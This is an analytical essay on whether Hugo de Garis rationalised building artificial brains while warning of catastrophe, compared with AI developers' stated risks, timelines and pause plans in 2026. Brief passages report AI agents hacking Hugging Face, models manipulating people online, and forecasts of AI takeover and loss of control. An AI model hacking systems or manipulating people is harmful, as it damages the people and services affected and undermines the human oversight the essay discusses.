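This argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose that extermination would kill 10 billion people and an artilect war would kill 4 billion. Lowering the chance of extermination by one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average, and raising the chance of war by one point would lead to 40 million deaths. A warning is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 2.5 points to the chance of war for every point it takes off the chance of extermination. If the war was already 95% likely, as "almost certain" suggests, a warning could add at most 5 points, or 200 million deaths on average,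 and cutting the chance of extermination by 2 points would offset that. But the warning could also make the war come sooner or kill more people, and de Garis had no way of knowing any of these numbers.

De Garis could have done more to avoid the problem, though. He named the two sides before either existed, asked audiences to vote for one, and told them that the Terrans would one day have to kill the Cosmists. Any Cosmists in the audience who believed him had a reason to arm themselves. Rotblat and his colleagues at Pugwash feared a war just as much, but they tried to get the opposing sides to meet.

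A warning may also encourage the wrong people to build. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that Germany might make an atomic bomb, and the American government eventually responded by making one. A defence minister who heard de Garis describe machines of godlike intelligence might well have decided that his own country should get them first.

### Bending like a reed

The former reporter who advised de Garis to tone down his warnings had practical reasons. He pointed out that journalists can bait a controversial figure into saying outrageous things, and warned that if de Garis let them cast him as Dr Frankenstein, the public and then its elected representatives might turn against his laboratory. De Garis agreed to be flexible and said he would keep his "finger to the wind" to test public opinion.

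Softening de Garis's forecast might have been a good idea, because it was overconfident and a calmer version would have been more accurate. It would have been reasonable for him to promise to tone it down whenever the evidence weakened. But he proposed to let public opinion decide when to soften it, and the public could turn against artificial brains because the evidence of danger was getting stronger.

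De Garis had a conflict of interest because he was trying to inform the public about a danger while protecting his own project from the public's reaction. Other fields try to control such conflicts. In many drug trials, an independent committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed, because the drug's developers have too much to lose. De Garis was unusually open about his conflict, and his appeal to Singer shows that he wanted somebody outside the field to examine the problem. He could have gone further by asking outside critics to review his results regularly and publish what they thought, whether or not it helped him.

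### Would anyone have listened if he had stopped?

A builder who warns the public is still better than one who says nothing. De Garis was open enough to give his critics most of the evidence they have used against him, and few researchers do that.

The best argument for warning the public while continuing to build is that a person who leaves may lose both his knowledge of the work and his audience. Rotblat's case gives this some support, because he had to keep quiet when he left Los Alamos in 1944. But he kept his knowledge, including what he had learned there about the hydrogen bomb, and he had an audience for the next sixty years, partly because he had left.

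De Garis's warnings depended less on his laboratory than he thought. He got the cover of *AI Magazine* while still a doctoral student, and interviewers were still asking him about the artilect war long after he retired. He hardly used inside knowledge in his warning, basing it on Moore's law, the number of atoms in an apple, the death tolls of past wars and a show of hands at his lectures. In the laboratory he learned that modules often evolved badly, which if anything suggested that the danger was further away. An employee who has seen secret test results at an AI company might have a much better reason to stay.

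The Discovery Channel wanted pictures of de Garis beside his machine, and would probably have been less interested in a worried academic who only had a graph to show. But he already had the machine by 2001. He could have stopped the work then and still given the same warning, and journalists would probably have been even more interested in hearing it from someone who had built the first machine for making artificial brains and decided to switch it off.

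## Was he reasoning towards a conclusion he already wanted?

In 2001 de Garis asked himself in print whether he should stop building brains, and answered no in about 200 words. He badly wanted to go on, so he may have decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. His estimates of when the machines would become useful, and when they would become dangerous, somewhat support this suspicion. His account of the danger itself supports it much less, because he described the danger in about the most alarming terms he could find. Any conclusion about what went on in his mind is a fairly weak inference.

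### How wishes affect reasoning

People engage in motivated reasoning when they weigh evidence and arguments in a way that favours the conclusion they want. Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments on it in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Someone with an "accuracy goal" wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a "directional goal" wants a particular answer. Kunda thought a directional goal changes which facts and rules people search for in their memories. They feel objective because they don't notice that the search is biased.

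In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led some students to think that introverts do better in life and others to think that extraverts do. Students led to favor introversion recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. But extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whatever the experimenters had told them. Kunda concluded that people come to believe what they want only as far as they can find a justification that seems reasonable.

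Wanting a conclusion can also change how much evidence a person asks for. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* features a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The participants put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it changed colour. Some believed that a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were ill. The paper never changed colour. Those who took this as bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

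Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, people who disliked the student turned over a few cards and stopped, while people who liked him kept turning over cards to find something nice to say.

Scientists can also be prone to motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies the subject, cites research suggesting that even experts sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports.

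But examining some arguments more critically than others doesn't prove that a person wants a particular conclusion. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that people examine an argument more critically if it conflicts with what they already believe. This can be sensible, as when a geographer is more skeptical of a flat-Earth pamphlet than of an atlas. We therefore need to test de Garis's record in ways that could show either that he was reasoning towards a conclusion he wanted or that he wasn't.

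| Question | Would suggest motivated reasoning | Would suggest the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Did he examine welcome and unwelcome claims equally hard? | He accepts welcome claims quickly | He looks for faults in both |
| Which way do his uncertain estimates lean? | They nearly all favour continuing | They fall on both sides |
| Did his conduct follow his reasons? | His reasons change but his work doesn't | His work changes when his reasons do |
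| Did he say what would make him stop? | He names nothing | He names a clear condition |

### What he wanted

De Garis was open about what he wanted. While still evolving networks on his Macintosh, he began to see himself as "Mr. Brain Builder", and he later hoped that history would call him the father of the artificial brain. He compared himself with Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun, who started with toy rockets and later received government money. De Garis wrote that his "ultimate goal" was to see at least part of humanity become Cosmist and succeed in building artilects.

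He also had a religious motive. De Garis regarded the traditional religions as superstition but still felt the craving that he thought had given rise to them. Friends in their sixties were dying, and his second wife had died of lung cancer about a year before he wrote the chapter on Cosmism. He read about the biology of ageing and stared at photographs of galaxies. He was "deeply moved" on the day it occurred to him that Cosmism was a religion a scientist could accept. He wanted to leave a mark after his death, as he supposed the pharaohs had, and called the artilect "a magnificent pyramid".

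On the first page of the book, he imagines a reader asking why he doesn't simply stop. He answers that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with awe, which "motivates me powerfully to continue, despite the possible horrible negative consequences". He argues only later that the work is safe, or that others would do it anyway. He may have added those arguments to justify a decision he had made on other grounds, but if he were trying to hide his real motive, he would hardly have put it on the first page.

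### Eight ways to avoid the war

Near the end of the book, de Garis lists eight futures in which humanity escapes a catastrophe, and rejects them all.

| Possible future | Why he rejected it |
|---|---|
| The Terrans quickly kill a few million Cosmists | Both sides will see the problem coming and have time to prepare |
| People get used to artilects, which then leave the Earth | Plausible, but Terran leaders would never accept the risk |
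| Cosmism becomes so unpopular that it dies out | Diehards would carry on, and a few hundred would be enough |
| Everyone becomes a Cyborg | Millions of people would refuse, and rich countries would convert faster than poor ones |
| The Cosmists flee into deep space and die there | They would plan too carefully, and the Terrans would hunt them down |
| The Cosmists flee and build artilects, which leave the solar system | It "might just be the one that happens in reality", but faster Terran missiles would probably catch the Cosmists first |
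| The Cosmists flee and build artilects, which die out or kill one another | The Terrans would not gamble on it |
| The Cosmists flee and build artilects, which more advanced artilects destroy | The advanced artilects would care more about the new artilects than about people |

Most of these futures would have been good news for de Garis, because if one of them was likely, he could have kept building artificial brains with a much clearer conscience. The people in Ditto and Lopez's experiment accepted good news readily, but he kept looking until he found something wrong with each piece of it. He also asked readers to send him better ideas. On this evidence, he was not reasoning towards reassurance.

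Some of his objections are poor, but their flaws make his forecast gloomier. He rejects the idea that artilects will leave the solar system, on the grounds that the Terrans would probably chase the fleeing Cosmists and destroy their spacecraft. Unless the Cosmists managed to hit back, a few hundred people would die and billions would live. De Garis didn't notice that this outcome would also avoid gigadeath, which someone looking for an excuse to keep building would probably have spotted.

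However, he may have wanted his forecast of war to be right, since his book, his planned film and much of his fame depended on it. When a reader suggested that machines might improve too fast for the two sides to form, de Garis remarked that this would destroy "the whole point of this book". Authors often grow attached to their forecasts, including dreadful ones. He also said that the forecast kept him awake at night, and nothing in his texts shows whether his attachment or his dread was stronger.

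The list also leaves out the most obvious way to avoid the war, and the one that would have cost him his dream. None of the eight futures has brain builders giving up the work before it becomes a large industry, or governments agreeing on a limit that holds. The nearest is the death of Cosmism, which he makes harder than it needs to be by requiring every Cosmist to lose faith. He did consider a general halt in his reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but thought it very unlikely.

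### The short case for continuing

De Garis spent about a thousand words on the eight futures and wrote an objection to each. His February 2001 essay makes the case for continuing in about 70 words. As in the book, he relies there on the claim that the machines will be useful for decades before they become dangerous, and he doesn't consider what might be wrong with it.

A word count is a crude basis for comparison. De Garis wrote one chapter on why humanity should build artilects and another on why it should not, but both deal with the final decision about artilects. He wrote only briefly about whether he should continue his own work in the meantime. Elsewhere in the book he argued that the industry would become almost impossible to stop. This was a serious objection to continuing, but he didn't apply it to his own plans.

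His dates are also suspiciously convenient. He put the benefits within 20 years and the danger more than 50 years away, which is the combination that makes continuing the work look most attractive. Someone who was generally enthusiastic or sceptical about technology might instead have put both early or both late.

An innocent explanation is that a machine that can clean a house is much easier to build than one that can outthink its owner. He also had a personal reason to want early artilects, because he longed to see one. His late date helped to justify his work, but it also meant that he would probably die first, a likelihood he called "a source of great frustration and disappointment".

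Even so, the question left plenty of room for bias. Kunda describes an experiment in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague qualities, such as sensitivity, than on clearly defined ones. They became more modest when the experimenters gave them a definition. De Garis thought humanity should decide once artificial brains "really do start becoming smart". That test is about as vague as sensitivity, so he could keep judging that the time had not come without feeling dishonest.

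De Garis made some effort to be fair to the other side. When his audiences split more evenly than he had expected, he changed his talks to present the horrors of gigadeath more clearly and the Terran arguments more strongly, to see if the vote would move. A speaker who only wanted support would not have done this. The vote still split almost evenly.

On the other hand, he had a flattering suspicion that people with higher IQs would be more open to Cosmism, though he admitted that he might be wrong. In his glossary, he wrote that Terrans don't see the big picture "or don't want to", which makes it easier to dismiss them without answering their arguments.

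### Ten years on the fence

For about ten years, de Garis presented both sides of the debate over whether humanity should build artilects evenly, and he began building artificial brains during that time. So for several years he told audiences that he had no settled view, while working full-time on what he hoped would be the artilects' predecessors. He continued this work after he decided in favour of building them.

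De Garis's conduct stayed the same when his stated opinion changed, which suggests that the opinion was not what kept him working. He could reply that the early machines were harmless, so the question of artilects did not yet apply to them. But he also wrote, "I am creating a technology that will enable artilects to be built."

The theory of cognitive dissonance would explain his change of mind. It holds that people who act against their own beliefs often feel an unpleasant tension and reduce it by changing the beliefs. By the time of Kunda's review, researchers thought this happened when a person freely chose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences. De Garis's situation fits that description closely. He drifted towards Cosmism while he was building artificial brains, and reported that the more he thought about artilects, the more of a Cosmist he felt.

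The shift in such experiments is usually modest, though. In one study Kunda describes, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech opposed the law less than other people did, but they still opposed it. This is equally compatible with de Garis remaining partly Terran and with him being a Cosmist at heart from the start who took ten years to admit it.

His main reason stayed the same. In 1989 he asked whether not building artilects would be a crime on a cosmic scale, and in 2001 he called holding back a "cosmic tragedy". Over the years he added other defences, such as the claim that it was too early to stop, but he didn't show the usual sign of motivated reasoning, which is to switch to a new reason whenever someone refutes the old one.

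The early date of his argument counts in his favour for another reason. Kunda reports experiments in which people reasoned more carefully if they knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards made no difference, because they had already absorbed the evidence in a biased way. De Garis described the danger to an audience of philosophers and AI researchers before he had a brain-building laboratory to defend. This doesn't apply to his reasons for continuing, because he wrote the fullest version of them after he had been running the project for years.

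The last of the four tests is whether he said what would make him stop, and he never did, even when he imagined the certain deaths of billions. Few researchers of any kind announce in advance what would make them quit, so this doesn't prove that no argument could have changed his mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of builders with a strong bias would fail to name a condition, and so would 70% of builders without one. A reader who first thought bias and no bias equally likely should then raise the chance of bias from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. His silence is a fault in how he handled the risk, but it is only weak evidence about why he went on.

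### Had he invested too much to quit?

By 2001 de Garis had spent eight years on the project, most of them in Japan, a country he said he hated. He stayed because it was paying for his machine. People often persist with something because of what economists call sunk costs, the money or time they have already spent on it and can't get back.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested this at a university theatre. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets each on average, and those with either discount used about 3.3. Everyone had the same right to attend, so the price already paid should not have mattered.

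Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival started selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the last of the money anyway. When another 60 people were asked whether to spend their last million dollars starting such a project despite the same competition, only 10 agreed. In a follow-up, participants who imagined having already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who had not. Having spent money on a project seems to make it look a little more promising.

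De Garis's optimism doesn't fit this pattern well. He made his boldest promise, a billion neurons by 2001, when he had barely started spending, and he became more modest as the costs rose. He also abandoned work that most of the people in the airline experiment would have finished. The three-dimensional version of his original cellular automata had tens of thousands of handwritten rules and was, in his words, "pretty well finished" when he gave it up for the simpler CoDi model.

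He held on only to the goal, and sunk costs don't explain that well, because he had the goal before he had the costs. The sunk cost effect may also be too weak to explain a career. In the theatre experiment, the difference between the groups was no longer significant in the second half of the season. The online essay *sunk cost* argues that the effect is probably a problem for big organisations, but that there is little evidence that it does real damage to individuals.

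### Guilt

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without feeling that they have done wrong. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he described eight ways they do this. People can give the harm a noble purpose, use bland words for it, or compare it with something worse. They can pass the responsibility to someone in authority or share it out among a group. They can also ignore the consequences, think of the victims as less than human, or blame them. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, students punished a group's mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks. Students who had overheard the group described as little better than animals chose stronger shocks.

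Parts of de Garis's writing match Bandura's list. He gave artilects the noblest purpose he could think of, and he belittled the people who might die for them. "As humans, we are nothing," he wrote, in the argument for Cosmism that he considered strongest. His praise of von Braun, whose government paid him to build "highly sophisticated rockets capable of travelling great distances", is also bland. Those rockets were the V-2s that Germany fired at London and Antwerp, and thousands of prisoners died making them. De Garis called the Nazis monsters elsewhere in the book, so he may just have been writing in a hurry, but he praised the achievement without mentioning the deaths it caused.

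In other ways de Garis did the opposite of what Bandura described. He used the word "gigadeath" rather than a euphemism. He asked whether a war caused by his work would make him a worse monster than Hitler, Stalin or Mao, instead of comparing himself with someone worse. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he had lived with the consequences of genocide for years. Moral disengagement is supposed to remove guilt, but he said that he still felt "terribly guilty", and he described a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants.

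Perhaps warning the public made de Garis feel that he had done his duty and could go on building artificial brains. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to reject sexist statements. Those participants were later more willing to say that a job would suit a man better, as if they had already proved that they weren't sexist. Psychologists call this moral licensing.

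The evidence for moral licensing has weakened since then. In 2014 Irene Blanken and colleagues reported that they had tried three times to reproduce another well-known licensing experiment and failed. Their 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies still found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected this figure for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method reduced it to 0.18 and another to -0.05, which is practically zero. An effect this doubtful can't explain much about one man's career, and de Garis never wrote as if his warnings had earned him the right to continue.

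### The simpler explanation

Perhaps de Garis valued artilects enormously and acted accordingly. That may have been foolish, but it wasn't necessarily self-deception. If he believed that one artilect was worth a trillion trillion trillion people, he hardly needed a careful argument to decide whether to keep working. This would explain why his case for continuing was so short and why he named no condition for stopping. If he had been a Cosmist all along, it would also explain why his work didn't change when he finally took a side.

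His lecture audiences give this reading some support. Most of the listeners who voted to build artilects presumably had no brain-building career to protect, so a person could reach de Garis's conclusion without sharing his professional interest in it. But raising a hand at a lecture took far less commitment than his choice to spend his life on the idea.

Wanting something is a legitimate reason to pursue it, at least when nobody else bears the risk, but it isn't evidence of when machines will become dangerous or whether the public will react in time. De Garis can fairly be accused of bias only where his wishes affected his answers to factual questions like these. The convenient dates are the best evidence that they did. His forecast of the war is evidence against such bias, because he made the likely consequences of his work look worse than the facts justified.

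The simpler explanation doesn't easily explain why de Garis also claimed that it was too early to stop and that others would succeed where he failed. If he acted purely on the worth of artilects, he didn't need those defences. But he was writing for a public that mostly didn't share his religion, and he may have chosen arguments he thought they would accept. That would make him an advocate, which is a less serious fault than deceiving himself, as long as he also believed the arguments.

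Both explanations are probably partly right. He wanted to build artilects and said so. He seems to have held his justifications for building them now to a lower standard than almost anything else in his book.

### What his texts can't settle

De Garis came close to describing motivated reasoning himself. He wrote that in his head he thought about the magnificence of the artilects, "persuading myself with arguments", while in his heart he was horrified. A little later he said that the arguments were so strong that he felt he had no "real alternative". These descriptions are in tension, because someone compelled by arguments doesn't need to persuade himself. But "persuading myself" may only be a loose way of saying that he found the arguments persuasive, and it would be unfair to conclude from two words that his reasoning was motivated.

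His texts show which reasons he gave, in what order, and which objections he left out, but not how he arrived at those reasons. He printed some harsh criticism, which few people in his position would have done, but he also chose which letters to include and edited most of them. If Kunda is right that people don't notice their own bias, he may have been biased despite his evident sincerity.

The experimenters could detect bias only because they compared groups of people who had the same information but different hopes. In Arkes and Blumer's experiment, one group had already invested money in the plane and the other had not. We have no one to compare de Garis with who had the same training and evidence but no wish to build a brain, so we can't see what he would have concluded without that wish.

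His critics may be biased too. Kahan warned in Discover against seeing motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with us. A reader repelled by the prospect of artilects will probably examine de Garis's excuses much harder than those of a scientist who takes risks to cure cancer.

Biased reasoning can still reach a true conclusion. Someone who badly wants a picnic may check forecasts until she finds a sunny one, and the sun may still come out. But her confidence is no longer good evidence about the weather, so her friends should check the forecasts themselves. Likewise, a reader has less reason to take de Garis's word that it was too early to stop, and more reason to check the claim. Part of it holds up, because his modules of 2001 were far too simple to endanger anyone, even if he also wanted to believe that.

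## What does the case show about AI developers who warn of catastrophe today?

De Garis's modules could not hurt anyone, but the AI systems of 2026 are far more capable, and some of the people who build them say the work could kill everybody. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

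In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building. In November he explained his reasons at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Like de Garis, he had thought about the danger before he had a project of his own. He was working on AI risks by 2016, before he helped found Anthropic, and he recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all.

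Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon were talking about their own companies, so the comparison with de Garis is not theirs. They also fear something different. De Garis was surest about a war between humans and much less sure that artilects would exterminate people, whereas Hubinger's estimate is about AI killing everyone. That estimate is a personal judgement and far below de Garis's "almost certain", but with about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction still means 800 million deaths on average.

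### How close is the danger?

De Garis expected machines to reach human intelligence after 2050, so he could say in 2001 that it was too early to stop. Developers in 2026 can't easily say the same. That November, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI progress. The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

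They changed their minds because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over even sooner, within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. It adds that there are many sceptics. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger himself regards the current risks as low.

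But even if the forecasters are wrong by ten years, the danger would arrive during the careers of today's developers, whereas de Garis expected to be dead by then. He also thought the public would need five to ten years to react once machines began to look intelligent, and if the forecasters are right, it has much less time than that.

AI systems have also begun to misbehave outside the laboratory. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models manipulating people on the internet. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they involve working systems, whereas de Garis's robot kitten never received its artificial brain.

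The laboratories also have much more influence than he did. Later developers used so little of his method that his work probably didn't speed up the field, while Amodei concedes that a leading company does. Suppose one researcher's work changes the chance of extinction by only one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 800 lives saved or lost. The people who stay at the laboratories and the people who leave disagree about which it is, and the calculation doesn't show who is right.

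### Do the builders want people replaced?

De Garis hoped that artilects would exist even if humanity didn't survive them. Amodei began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the most effective way to speed up that work. He lists better medicine, less poverty and a better quality of life as the benefits of AI. He treats losing control of a model as a failure that developers must prevent, whereas a Cosmist could regard an artilect that ignored human orders as a success.

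This is the biggest difference between the two men, and it gives Amodei a better argument for imposing a risk on other people. De Garis mostly offered the public a religion it didn't share, whereas Amodei offers better medicine, which people with no interest in AI might accept some risk to get. But nobody has asked them whether they would, and a developer's good intentions don't reduce a 10% chance of dying.

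Good intentions help if they lead developers to build something safer. Otherwise, the developers could bring about what the Cosmists want without wanting it themselves. Benton describes the companies' goal as "superintelligence", meaning an AI system much smarter than any human. That is much less than an artilect, but de Garis doubted that people could keep control of any machine that improves itself. If he was right, it makes little difference that today's developers want to keep control.

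Some people still hold views similar to the Cosmists'. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. But the leaders who warned of catastrophe in 2026 mostly said they were trying to avoid the end of human control.

### Safety work

De Garis did no safety research and rejected every safeguard his readers proposed, whereas Hubinger's whole job is safety research. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

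Hubinger, who heads an alignment team at Anthropic, is less confident. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. De Garis thought no safeguard would ever work on the technology he was building, whereas Anthropic employs a team to develop safeguards while other teams make its AI more capable.

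It would be unfair to call the brake team a sham. Coxon, who had good reason to be critical, thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but he did not call it fake. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the forum user RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

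Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team, thinks the problem is competition rather than any one company. He argues that falling behind does a company so much harm that every company invests too little in safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, criticizes the companies more harshly. He told diplomats in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions, and plead that they are locked in a race.

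Amodei has also asked for more than de Garis, who wanted people to debate artilects early. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the companies with roughly the access of employees, and limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the most advanced models progress. These proposals are specific enough that legislators could vote on them and an AI company could be caught breaking the rules.

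### Should the most careful builder lead?

Amodei's main reason for building AI is that a careful company can make the whole industry safer. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it to keep up. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei gives an example from recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

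De Garis did not have Amodei's argument, since he never claimed that his artilects would be safer than anyone else's. The argument is also better than claiming only that others would do the work anyway, which shows at most that a builder does no harm. If Amodei is right, Anthropic does some good by taking part.

RogerDearnaley illustrates a simpler version of the argument with rough numbers. In this example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the decisive systems quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does, so Anthropic seems to make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

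The numbers look less favourable if Anthropic might not be the first to build those systems. If its chance of being first is one in three, the overall chance of a good outcome is 1/3 x 80% + 2/3 x 60%, or about 67%. That is only 7 percentage points more than the 60% the world would have had without Anthropic. If its participation also makes everyone hurry, lowering every company's chance of success by 7 points, the total falls back to about 60% and Anthropic has achieved nothing. If its example instead raises its competitors' chance from 60% to 70%, the total rises to about 73%, and Anthropic has done a lot of good. The argument depends on which of these effects is bigger, and nobody knows that.

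Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies does more harm than good. He accepts that Anthropic induces them to copy its standards, but he considers those standards woefully inadequate and thinks Anthropic also induces the companies to race towards superintelligence. He also notes Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could then set a good example from second place without pushing the frontier forward so hard. Amodei would answer that Anthropic does more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead.

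Every company can also use the argument at once. In an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that each American company believes it must get there before the others because each claims that only it will use the technology morally. At most one company can be the most careful, so if three of them race because each thinks it is, at least two are wrong about that, and all three have made the race faster.

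The comparison between Anthropic and its competitors also leaves out the possibility that everyone slows down. Amodei wants to slow down and work with China on safety, but he thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American developers would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

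Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of delay, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei could reply that a pause would use up the lead and might gain nothing. But Lifland's plan shows that a developer can take foreign competition seriously without concluding that it should continue at nearly full speed.

### Money and love of the work

De Garis had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab when it went bankrupt. People at a successful AI company may have much more to gain by staying. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as advertising. However, he still had a financial stake in the industry through his shares in OpenAI.

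The companies' leaders also have to consider their investors, and Bengio accepts that shareholders and the profit motive put real constraints on them. Anthropic acknowledges in its share prospectus that the technology poses existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of what anybody at the company believes.

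Amodei answers the suspicion about money by writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, to do what its mission required. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Researchers can be biased without owning shares, as Bengio's account of himself shows. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to in order to continue the work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, he realised how far the field had advanced and decided to devote himself to reducing the risks.

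Like Bengio, de Garis loved his work and said that the danger was decades away. Bengio's confession makes it easier to believe that de Garis reasoned the same way, though it can't prove it. Bengio changed course after his reason for continuing stopped being credible in 2022, but de Garis retired before anything similar happened to him.

### What would make them stop?

De Garis never named anything that would make him stop, but Amodei, who believes that people can build AI safely, writes, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

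This is better than nothing, because it commits the company publicly and gives employees something to quote. But it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and people who want to continue may be slow to change their minds. A condition such as a failed test, checked by someone outside the company, would be much harder to explain away. Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence evidently did not meet Anthropic's condition, presumably because Amodei thinks developers can still find one.

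Anthropic has also delayed its own work, which de Garis never did. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He explained that the company had decided it needed better alignment and better security against theft before training the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, and Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

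The AI Futures Project estimated how much delay these steps would cause. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reran the project's model for the waiting periods.

| Measure | Estimated delay according to Lifland | Estimated delay according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | |
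| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all office work | 37 days before superintelligence |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days before superintelligence, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model, so their results are not independent confirmation. All of these figures could be far wrong, because nobody has seen AI automate its own research.

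The six-week delay gains so little time because staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they already have, so most of the lost time doesn't carry over. The wait gains more time because it applies again to each new model, and the delays add up.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. Giving up six weeks may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over a competitor but make everyone else little safer, because it would hardly change the date when somebody builds a dangerous system.

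Two or three more days are still worth something. If 8 billion people were going to die, living another two and a half days each would give them about 55 million more years of life in total. But the world mainly needs time to learn how to align a superintelligence, and nobody expects to learn that in a few days.

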